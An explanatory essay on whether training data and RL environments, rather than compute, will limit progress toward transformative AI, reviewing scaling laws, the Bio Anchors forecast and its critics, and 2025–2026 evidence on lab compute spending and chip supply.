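# Will data and training environments, rather than compute, hold back transformative AI?

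## What does it mean for data, rather than compute, to hold AI back?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by automating most scientific and technical work. Many forecasts of when it will arrive are based on compute, the computing power that developers use for training, experiments and running their models, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Forecasters estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, and when a developer could afford that much. This assumes that suitable training data will be available by then. Critics doubt this and expect data to become the scarce input. Defenders reply that once compute is plentiful, developers will shift their effort to producing whatever data they lack.

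Someone can accept that data is a costly input and still doubt that a lack of it will delay transformative AI by years. To see what would settle the question, it helps to know what training uses up and what economists mean when they say that one input holds back the rest.

### What the two stages of training consume

A language model is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of mostly human-written text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. Pretraining therefore requires text as well as compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, it takes weeks or months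 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm strengthens the strategies that scored well. Text alone is not enough for this. Developers also need environments, tasks and graders, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at start-ups and AI labs for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. An environment is the software in which the model acts, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task is an instruction to achieve something in that environment. A grader is the test, rubric or second model that scores the attempt.

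Suppose a programmer fixes a reported bug in a public software project, and the project keeps the report, the fix and the tests that check it. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn such records into training material. They use the code from before the fix as the environment, the bug report as the task, and the tests as the grader. They accept a grader only if it fails on the broken code, passes on the repaired code, and runs the program instead of searching the files for the expected lines.

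The model then reads files, edits them and runs commands until it submits a repair. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Developers have the model try the same task many times because the common algorithms learn by comparing attempts. If one rollout passes and another fails, the model learns to favour what the successful one did. If every rollout passes or every one fails, there is no difference to learn from, as Barber and Denain explain. A task is therefore no longer useful for training a model that has mastered it, and developers need harder tasks as models improve.

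The AI company Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For the main RL run, it gathered several million tasks, kept nearly one million, and generated over 100 million rollouts, about a hundred per task on average. Pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 chips, and the RL run took four weeks on about 10,500 chips of the same type. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the training that follows pretraining as only moderately compute-intensive, which no longer fits a case like Beam. Pretraining and RL compete for the same chips but use quite different stocks of data.

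### What more compute buys when the text is fixed

For pretraining there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to predict the token and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its parameters on any one token, so training it on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion operations, or roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

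Training a model with 100 billion parameters on one pass through 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer then gets ten times the compute but no more text, it can train a model with a trillion parameters, train the original model on ten passes through the same text, or do some of each. How much would the extra compute improve the model?

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, offers a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

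L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and it shrinks as N grows. The last term is the error from training on too little text. It shrinks only as D grows, so if D is fixed, buying more chips doesn't reduce it.

The table shows how much avoidable error remains as compute grows. It sets both exponents at 0.35, a value that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also uses. The starting point is the best split of compute between model size and text, where equal exponents make the two avoidable error terms the same size. Each term starts at 100.

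| Compute | Tokens fixed, all extra compute goes into parameters | Parameters and tokens grow together |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 200 | 200 |
| 10× | 145 | 134 |
| 100× | 120 | 89 |
| 1,000× | 109 | 60 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0 |

Without new text, the first tenfold increase in compute is still well worth having, but the third brings very little. A hundredfold increase in compute with ten times the text is better than unlimited compute with no new text. The Chinchilla paper's estimates pair a model of 10 billion parameters with about 205 billion tokens and a model of one trillion parameters with about 21 trillion, so 10,000 times the compute calls for roughly 100 times the text.

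The table assumes fresh text and one standard recipe, but developers can do better. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, too many passes over the text made the models worse because they began to memorise it, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When the researchers penalised large parameter values about 30 times more heavily than normal, larger models helped again. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best result, even with unlimited compute.

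So compute can stand in for some data, and better methods lower the floor on loss, though they did not remove it in this experiment. The experiment was also small, using about a hundred-thousandth as much text as Beam, and the claim that the gain persists at larger scale rests on extrapolation. A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into the ability to do a job.

### How to tell which input binds

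Economists who advise poor countries face a similar problem, since such countries usually lack many things at once. In *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, Rodrik argues that not all constraints bind equally and that the sensible strategy is to find the most serious one. In the framework he built with Ricardo Hausmann and Andrés Velasco, the most binding constraint is the one whose removal would yield the most growth, according to the summary in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*. By the same definition, the binding constraint on AI is the input that would speed progress most if developers had a little more of it. Adding more of the other inputs achieves little until that constraint is eased.

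In the table, after the thousandfold increase with fixed text, doubling the parameters would remove about 2 points of error, while doubling the tokens would remove about 22. Either step would double the compute required. Text is clearly the limiting input at that point, though at the start the two steps would have reduced error by the same amount.

Barber and Denain call the creation of environments and tasks a key bottleneck, and also report that labs spend far more on compute than on environments. Both can be true, because a bottleneck depends on how much progress labs would get from spending an extra dollar, not on how much they already spend. A shortage of environments can limit what labs gain from a much larger compute budget.

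If data were the main constraint, we would expect extra compute on the same data to improve models only a little. Good data would become more expensive and take longer to arrive, and developers would train repeatedly on their best text and divert chips to making or cleaning data. If compute were the main constraint, more chips on the same data would keep improving models, and usable text and tasks would go unused because developers lacked the chips to train on them. Rising data prices alone are weak evidence that data is the constraint, since a developer whose compute has just doubled wants more tasks to train on, whether or not tasks are scarce. They are stronger evidence when the returns to compute are falling at the same time.

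Real training runs rarely show clearly whether data or compute was the constraint. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that capabilities kept improving as RL compute increased, with no sign of a plateau. However, Reflection changed the mixture of tasks five times during the run, which weakens this as evidence that compute was the constraint. Beam's score on one software-engineering benchmark rose from 35% to 41% over the last fifth of the run, but the team added a harder set of software tasks early in that period, which may account for some of the gain. A proper test would vary only the compute and keep the tasks fixed.

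If data does hold AI back, whether it delays AI by years depends on the kind of shortage. Some shortages can be fixed by paying for more data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. Hiring twice as many people would produce twice as much. Other shortages take time to fix, however much money is spent. If only one person holds a role, the AI system would have to learn by shadowing that person, and the results of a five-year drug trial take five years to arrive.

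A hard limit on data also differs from a rising cost. The stock of text that people wrote before 2020 is fixed, and no amount of money can add to it. By contrast, developers can always commission another thousand coding tasks, though each batch may cost more than the last because the model can already do the easy ones. Rising costs are enough to make data expensive, but a delay of years would require a hard limit that developers can't work around, a wait that money can't shorten, or costs that exceed even very large budgets.

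### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Data" also covers several things that can run short separately. The essay from Forethought uses a division that its author credits to Herbie Bradley:

- **Quantity** means more data of a kind that the developer already has, such as more coding environments at the same level of difficulty.
- **Quality** means better examples of the same skills, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems.
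- **Coverage** means data on knowledge or skills that are missing altogether, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

Beam's pretraining data shows why a single count of tokens can mislead. Reflection had 13.7 trillion unique tokens and repeated some of them to reach 23.8 trillion. It used the code 2.3 times on average and the science and technical text 2.1 times, but left more than a quarter of its multilingual web text unused. Reflection still had text to train on, but it wanted more of particular kinds than it had, and more ordinary web pages would not have helped much.

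Coverage is the hardest of these to discuss in general, because which data are missing depends on what the AI system is supposed to do. The definition of transformative AI doesn't specify this, and at least three routes to it need different data.

To automate AI research, developers need models that can write code and judge well which experiments are worth running. Training material for writing code is abundant, but Forethought finds much less for judging experiments. However, AI companies do this research themselves, so they can watch where a model fails and build training material for that failure.

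Automating science more broadly requires tasks from many fields, and somebody has to check that the science in them is sound. *POSEIDON* (2026) presents 97,659 training tasks for scientific agents, drawn from code repositories. Its designers verify that each environment runs and that the grader rejects wrong answers, much as they would for a coding task, and then check separately that the task is scientifically meaningful. But tasks from code repositories can teach only the part of science done on a computer. For the rest, an agent has to wait for each experiment to finish before it gets feedback.

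Automating most ordinary jobs would require the widest range of data. Procedures differ between employers, much of what workers know has never been written down, and firms with useful records may refuse to share them because the records give them an advantage over competitors. A developer could therefore have enough data to automate AI research but almost none on how an insurance office handles a disputed claim.

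## Where does the argument come from, and do its premises hold?

The dispute over data grew out of a forecast about compute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report titled *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, now known as Bio Anchors. She used the human brain as a rough guide to how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, then estimated when a developer could afford that much.

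### How Bio Anchors works

For her main estimates, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training compute = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person would in one second. For a model that reads text, that is three or four words. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. KPᵅ is the number of such trials that training requires. It grows with P, the number of parameters, and Cotra based K and α on theory and on past training runs. (This α is not the exponent in the Chinchilla formula.)

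The horizon length, H, depends on the task. A model that answers customer service calls can learn mostly from whether its next few words make sense, so H is short. If it takes two years to find out whether a research project was worth doing, each trial requires two years' worth of the model's computation. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴. She considered values of H from one second to several years plausible, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

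Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarizes the estimates as roughly 10³² FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10³⁴ for medium ones and 10³⁷ for long ones. Cotra gave these three estimates a combined 65% of the weight. She gave another 25% to other biological comparisons, which ranged from the computation a brain performs while growing up (about 10²⁸ FLOP) to the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons (about 10⁴¹). She gave the last 10% to the possibility that every estimate was too low. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger. This gave a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

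In the formula, H × KPᵅ is a length of time, so it also implies an amount of experience. Dividing 10³² FLOP by 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. In text, that is over a thousand times as many words as Beam's pretraining run processed. With long horizons, the total rises to about 30 trillion years. Cotra's forecast covers the compute needed to process this experience, but not the work of obtaining it.

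### What the report does with data

There were good reasons to focus on compute. Epoch AI points out that many successful algorithms were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them at scale. Compute had grown about 10 billion-fold since 2010, while one measure of algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. Compute also has a natural unit, unlike data.

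The report does include a caveat that a fully precise forecast would lower the probability "by some amount" because datasets and environments might be missing when the compute becomes available. It gives no figure for the reduction.

In a later section of the report, Cotra considered whether training data or environments could be a bottleneck. She argued, in part, that the model would use far more compute than its environment. Text, code, images, audio and video take almost no compute to serve. Abstract mathematical worlds might also take little compute to run and still be rich enough to train very capable agents. Cotra thought material like this would probably be enough for a transformative model, though she wasn't confident. The comparison would be less clear if training needed a detailed simulated world, but she still expected the model to use most of the compute, since game-playing agents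 already used about as much as the games themselves and had plenty of room to grow. The formula therefore has no term for running the environment.

This argument is about whether developers would have enough chips to run an environment, not who would build the environment or how to score what the model does in it.

Cotra acknowledged in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that developers might be able to afford the compute and know how to train the AI but still lack the data and environments. She thought that leaving such things out of her forecasting model caused smaller errors than the uncertainty already within it, since its estimate of the compute required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. That was a reasonable defence at the time, because a careful treatment of data would hardly change a forecast based on such a vague compute estimate. Such a treatment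 matters more as the uncertainty about compute shrinks.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, described the problem more concretely in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers. He wrote that developers have to find a way to give the AI a huge number of tries at the key task, and that this might be "prohibitively difficult".

### greghb's objection and the replies

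Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, attacked Bio Anchors in 2021, and Karnofsky published a reply defending it. In the discussion that followed, a reader with the username greghb, who had worked on tests for language models, argued that the report's brief remark about datasets and environments was its weakest part.

In greghb's view, developers of language models had been lucky. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, learned by predicting the next word, and people had already written vast amounts of text for other reasons, so developers had an obvious use for more compute. If that approach reached its limit, they would need other training data, and nobody knew what it would look like. The only upper bound greghb could suggest for that data was the complete history of the Earth since life began.

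The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that money can buy most kinds of data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend another $1 billion on data, enough to employ 2,000 professionals at $100,000 a year for five years. The company would also need to succeed at only one transformative task, so a data shortage would cause a delay only if it blocked every such task. And people become generally intelligent with fairly little data, so learning that way is clearly possible.

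greghb suspected selection bias. It seems that money can buy most data because the datasets we know of are the ones that were easy to make, such as translated texts and captioned videos. The comparison with people didn't help much either, since evolution had already shaped the infant brain, while Bio Anchors assumes a network with no such head start. As for having many tasks to choose from, greghb thought that most transformative tasks might reduce to one another and so be equally hard. Question answering includes translation, for example, because you can ask how to say a passage in French.

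I think this last point helps Kokotajlo more than greghb.

If tasks reduce to one another, a developer can solve whichever has the best data and use that solution for the others. The tasks would be equally hard to solve, but collecting data would be only as hard as it is for the best-documented task.

Karnofsky agreed with greghb on most of the specific points. He considered datasets and environments a plausible major blocker, and he found this objection stronger than the ones Yudkowsky had focused on. He also doubted that there were many independent transformative tasks, because transformative events would then be more common in history. (Their rarity suggests that the tasks are hard, but not that data on them would be hard to collect.) Still, he stayed sympathetic to the report's dates. If compute became plentiful and data became the main obstacle, he expected efforts to become "heavily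 focused there". His reasons amount to six premises:

1. Effort follows the bottleneck.
2. The internet and AI products will supply more and more data about human life, and AI will help to find and clean it.
3. Developers can record researchers, contractors and volunteers at work.
4. Automating science and engineering might be enough, and digital records capture much of that work.
5. AIs that compete with one another can provide the challenge that makes an environment worth learning from.
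6. Developers have several decades to do all this.

Karnofsky concluded that if there is a way that isn't prohibitively difficult, people will probably find it in time. Even a long and well-funded search can fail, so his argument also depends on the premises about where the data would come from.

### Has effort followed the bottleneck?

Companies have already shifted effort towards data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that their spending on external data rose within two years to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. Some guesses put data generation at around 20% of compute, which would mean each company spends billions more internally. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Kokotajlo had imagined that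 much being spent over five years.

A few years earlier, a commenter on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* argued that few people working on deep RL would name a lack of unsolved environments as their biggest problem, and that GPT-3 had not completed even one pass through its training text. Both observations fit Karnofsky's premise, since developers had little reason to pay for more environments or data when they weren't short of either.

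The same commenter mentioned Universe, OpenAI's large collection of games and web tasks for training agents, which failed even though it had plenty of tasks. So a developer can pay for environments and still not get a capable agent. Transformer concludes only that if money can overcome the data bottleneck, it will.

### Data from products and from recorded experts

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky describes how products might supply data. In his scenario, AI systems first prove useful at a few narrow tasks. As businesses adopt these systems, developers collect data on how people use them, learn what stops the systems from doing more, and train broader ones.

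This works best for tasks that people already give to AI. A coding assistant can collect its users' corrections, but few people will hand an AI a two-year research programme before it can manage a two-week project, so data on the longest tasks would come last. Cotra and Narayanan also discuss, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, how products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to fail in real conditions before they can learn from their failures. Customers may not want to test unreliable products, and developers have to wait for the data, though the wait matters much less for software.

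Karnofsky also expected AI to help prepare the data. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* thinks AI help with building environments already has some effect, probably a substantial one, but that AIs would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly on their own. Models improve quickly, so that judgement may not hold for long. For now, it supports the claim that AI makes data cheaper, but not the stronger claim that AI removes the need for people to make it.

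Recording experts is clearly feasible. Forethought notes that labs already pay people for expert trajectories, which are step-by-step records of how an expert does a task. The difficulty is recording enough of their work. Kokotajlo's 2,000 professionals would produce 10,000 years of work in five years, while the short-horizon version of Bio Anchors implies a need for about 300 million years of experience, which is 30,000 times as much.

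So recordings can't replace the bulk of training. They can help only if a model has already learned enough from other material to pick up a new skill from little data. Karnofsky expected something like this. He thought extensive training could produce a network that learns as efficiently as a person, though he didn't think an untrained one would. His premise about recording experts therefore depends on sample efficiency and transfer, and hiring more experts won't make up for a model that lacks them.

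### Is science easy to capture?

Karnofsky's target was AI that automates the work needed to speed up science and technology, and such AI wouldn't need data on every job. Scientists and engineers record more of their work than people in most occupations do, in papers, code, measurements and designs. But these records mainly cover finished work. A paper describes the experiment a team ran and seldom the ones it considered and rejected, although choosing between experiments is a large part of research.

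How much this matters depends on whether research breaks down into short steps. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that gets a million tries at reading a partly finished essay and writing a good next sentence. It might learn to write whole essays without ever training on writing one from start to finish. If research is similar, even incomplete records contain a great many useful tries. Otherwise, each try lasts as long as a project, and the number of projects ever recorded is tiny compared with the number of tries in Cotra's formula.

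Cotra thought that a transformative model might need long horizons, because it might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting many years. She also described ways researchers might shorten the horizon of a task that looks long. According to Karnofsky, some of the report's technical reviewers were more optimistic and expected the most important tasks to be among the cheaper ones to train on.

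The premise is strongest for software and AI research, and weaker for laboratory science, where an agent has to wait for its experiments. If automating AI research alone were enough for transformative AI, Karnofsky would need the premise to hold only for software and AI research.

### Could AIs provide the challenge for each other?

Karnofsky suggested that most of what makes the human environment interesting and challenging comes from competing with other people. If so, developers might not need to reproduce the real world in detail. They could put AIs into a fairly simple world, let them compete, and select the ones that do best.

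The board game Go provides some support. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, first learned to imitate expert players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor used no expert games, so in Go, compute replaced human data completely.

However, the rules of Go determine who has won. If AIs competed to write the best scientific paper, they would have opponents of the right difficulty, but someone would still have to judge whether the papers were correct, and a poor judge would reward papers that merely looked convincing. A contest for survival needs no judge, but the skills that help an AI survive in a simple world may be of little use for running a laboratory.

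Karnofsky expected this kind of training to need a lot of compute, even without counting what it would take to simulate a rich world. It would therefore replace a shortage of data with a need for more chips, which helps only if chips are plentiful. Competition alone is plausibly enough for games and perhaps for parts of mathematics, but there is little evidence that it can teach the broad skills that transformative AI would need.

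### How much time is there?

The premise about time has aged worst. Karnofsky didn't regard Bio Anchors as a way to find the most likely year for transformative AI, because it leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter. He used it to set rough limits on reasonable forecasts. He gave his own probabilities along with the range of views he could sympathise with:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
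|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

His figure for 2060 rests partly on the availability of data. He wrote that by then developers would be "swimming in compute" and would have had 40 years to improve algorithms, build AI businesses and collect data from them. He was much more cautious about 2036. He thought 15 years might not be enough to assemble the right training data and environments, even with plenty of compute.

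Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years can't rely on 40 years of data collection. Cotra underestimated the annual growth in effective compute, according to a review discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. If the chips arrive earlier than she expected, developers have less time to prepare data for them and are more likely to have to wait for it.

However, the amount of work matters as well as the number of years. Karnofsky noted that most of the effort ever put into transformative AI is likely to fall within this century. Money can speed up much of that work, but not when results take years to arrive or when the design of each environment depends on how the last model failed.

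A later essay, *Data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, challenges forecasts that extend recent trends in the length of tasks AI can complete. It argues that the apparently smooth trend consists of separate paradigms, much as Moore's Law, the exponential improvement in computer chips, consists of overlapping S-shaped curves. For instance, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came largely from scaling up pretraining, and later gains need a different source. This is a good reason not to assume the trend will continue by itself. But Moore's Law continued for decades because engineers kept finding new technologies as old ones reached their limits, and Karnofsky expects AI developers to do roughly the same with data.

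### Which of greghb's doubts remain?

greghb asked whether text contains enough signal to learn physics. Some physics textbooks print the answers to their exercises at the back, so a model would have to be able to do the exercises to predict those answers well. greghb doubted that GPT-3 was learning anything like this. Leading models in 2026 can solve much harder mathematics and physics problems than GPT-3 could, so the doubt was too strong, at least about what models could eventually learn.

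It is less clear how much of this they learned from text. Barber and Denain recount that OpenAI's o1 started a wave of RL training on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check, and models since then have learned from such problems as well as from text. But RL can strengthen a strategy only if some attempts succeed, so pretraining on text must have taught the models enough mathematics to get some problems right. Developers then made the additional training material that greghb had thought they might not know how to make.

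greghb had also seen very little progress on datasets in the previous ten years. That has changed, as the market for environments shows. Developers who wanted to go beyond predicting text were not stuck, at least in mathematics and programming.

The measurement problem is only partly solved. In 2021 greghb pointed out that the evidence connecting better text prediction to better use of language included two very small experiments, with 8 and 24 data points. Both relied on people's impressions of whether the output seemed human. Developers can now run tests on code and check answers in much of mathematics, but they have no comparable test for whether a research question was worth asking.

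No one knows what data would be sufficient for general intelligence, either. Kokotajlo thought Bio Anchors already gave about a 5% probability to data being a very strong bottleneck. He invited greghb to raise the figure to 25% if 5% seemed too low, but neither of them had a way to calculate the right number.

Selection bias also remains a concern, because developers have made the most progress on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the easiest to turn into training material. Both greghb and Karnofsky would have expected success there. They would disagree about tasks whose results are slow to arrive or hard to judge, so progress on those would be much better evidence that developers can produce whatever data they need.

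## Is compute plentiful yet?

Karnofsky's reply to greghb describes what developers will do once they are "swimming in compute". If developers are still short of chips, that situation has not yet arisen, so neither Karnofsky's optimism nor greghb's doubts have been fully tested.

Compute could be plentiful in several senses. Developers might be able to afford training runs as large as Bio Anchors estimated transformative AI would require. They might have enough chips that they no longer need to ration them between researchers and customers. Or they might have so many that adding more would hardly improve their models. Data would be the binding constraint only in this last case. A developer can have plenty of compute in one sense but not in another. For example, it might ration chips because customers pay well for them, even if another training run on the same data would hardly improve its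 models.

### How large are training runs compared with Bio Anchors?

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Cotra's lowest estimate of what a transformative model might need was about 10²⁸ FLOP, or 20 times as much. She based it on the computation a brain performs as a person grows up. Her estimate for training with short horizons was 200,000 times as much as Grok 4 took.

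However, those estimates assumed the algorithms of 2020, and better algorithms achieve the same results with fewer operations. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox compared two forecasts, one from Cotra and one from Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The forecasts had effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, growing 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, because training compute alone grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year. Over five years, the forecast rate gives an increase of about 600 times and the actual rate about 140,000 times.

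Most of the error in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts came from underestimating algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was 200%. They were close on spending and chip prices, though they left out the trend towards longer training runs. Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study of how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and later research found that efficiency improves much faster on harder tasks. With Epoch AI's growth rates, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 instead of 2043.

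If efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, one operation in 2025 achieved as much as about 243 operations in 2020. The table compares Grok 4 with Cotra's estimates before and after this adjustment.

| Bio Anchors estimate | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Grok 4, unadjusted | Grok 4, adjusted for efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brain growing up | 10²⁸ | 20 times too small | 12 times larger than needed |
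| Short horizons | 10³² | 200,000 times too small | 800 times too small |
| Medium horizons | 3 × 10³⁴ | 60 million times too small | 250,000 times too small |
| Long horizons | 10³⁷ | 20 billion times too small | 80 million times too small |

Grok 4 wasn't transformative. Perhaps the lowest estimate, to which Cotra gave only 5% of the weight, was too low. Or perhaps the run had enough compute but lacked something else, such as the right data. We can't tell which from this comparison. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, training runs will reach the short-horizon estimate in 2028 and the medium-horizon one in late 2030.

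Some of the gain that Crox credits to algorithms may come from better training data, which also lets a model reach a given score with less compute. The two effects are hard to separate. If data does account for some of the gain, anyone who extrapolates this trend is already assuming that developers will keep improving their data.

### Do labs still ration chips?

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic's spending has roughly quadrupled each year, and OpenAI's has tripled.

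Anthropic still doesn't have enough compute. The IPO prospectus it published in October 2026 describes a "compute-constrained environment" where customers want more than the company can supply. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the prospectus to work out where the compute went, though the figures for free access and research are estimates.

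| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The share of Anthropic's chips going to training, research and internal use rose from about half to two thirds, even though customers were asking for more compute. This suggests the company still expected a lot from extra research compute. If a lack of data had made further experiments pointless, selling the compute would have made more sense. The evidence is indirect, because that share includes employees using Claude for their own work, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

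A small part of spending on research compute goes to the training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest pays for experiments, models that are never released, and synthetic data (training material made by AI systems). Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending.

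In principle, OpenAI could have made its final runs several times larger by cancelling all its other uses of compute. But it would have had to guess which methods work at that scale, and it would have had less synthetic data to train on. Labs also use chips to produce data, so a lab may be short of data partly because it is short of compute.

Demand also seems to be growing faster than the capacity to meet it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate with Kimi K2.6, a large open model, with results adjusted to match 111 real performance tests. The chips could produce about 20 billion tokens per second for short requests but only 500 million for the very long ones common in agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps. Capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens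 AI providers process was growing about tenfold. Anthropic had already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours.

The researchers stress that these measures of demand are rough, since a count of tokens doesn't show how many came from small, cheap models. Capacity has also grown faster than chip counts alone would suggest. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. This faster growth narrows the gap between capacity and demand but doesn't close it.

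The leading labs can be short of compute even when the world as a whole is not. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A lab that needs more chips can therefore outbid other users for them, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026.

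OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world's total for long. Suppose they have a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their supply every year while the total triples. They would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their supply could grow only as fast as the total, unless investment in chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, more than doubled annually. According to the essay, that much investment would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

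### What limits the supply of chips?

The bottleneck keeps moving within the supply chain. In 2025 manufacturers could make enough processors, but not enough of the fast memory that sits beside them or of the advanced packaging that joins the two, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory now accounts for 63% of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that its customers were still asking for more. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

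Money hasn't been the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres, much of it arranged before the company's revenue took off in 2026. Anthropic has since committed to far more, though estimates vary widely. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives one total. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites two others, $518 billion and $807 billion, which it says count different arrangements. The total is redacted in the filing itself.

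These commitments could make compute plentiful if demand for AI products stops growing. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, while the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for the company's products is close to levelling off. Anthropic would then have spare chips for training, but less money for everything else, including data.

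### The four ceilings of 2024

In its 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. Mobile phone use, at its fastest in the 1980s, only doubled each year. Epoch AI considered four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency. For each, it estimated how far supply could expand by 2030 and how large a training run that would allow. The lowest of the four estimates is the overall limit.

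Latency is the least familiar of the four constraints. A model learns in steps, and each step has to finish before the next can start. Each step has a minimum duration because data takes time to move within and between chips. Beyond a certain size, a training run would therefore take too long, however many chips the developer had.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. The biggest obstacles were power and chip production, according to The Decoder's report on the study. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to run short of electricity and chips before data.

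That ranking came from a period when, for most models, pretraining took about a hundred times as much compute as all later training. The data ceiling was therefore mainly a limit on pretraining data, and whether enough text exists is a separate question. When the study was written, it would have been hard to foresee how much RL labs would soon do, or how many environments and tasks they would need for it.

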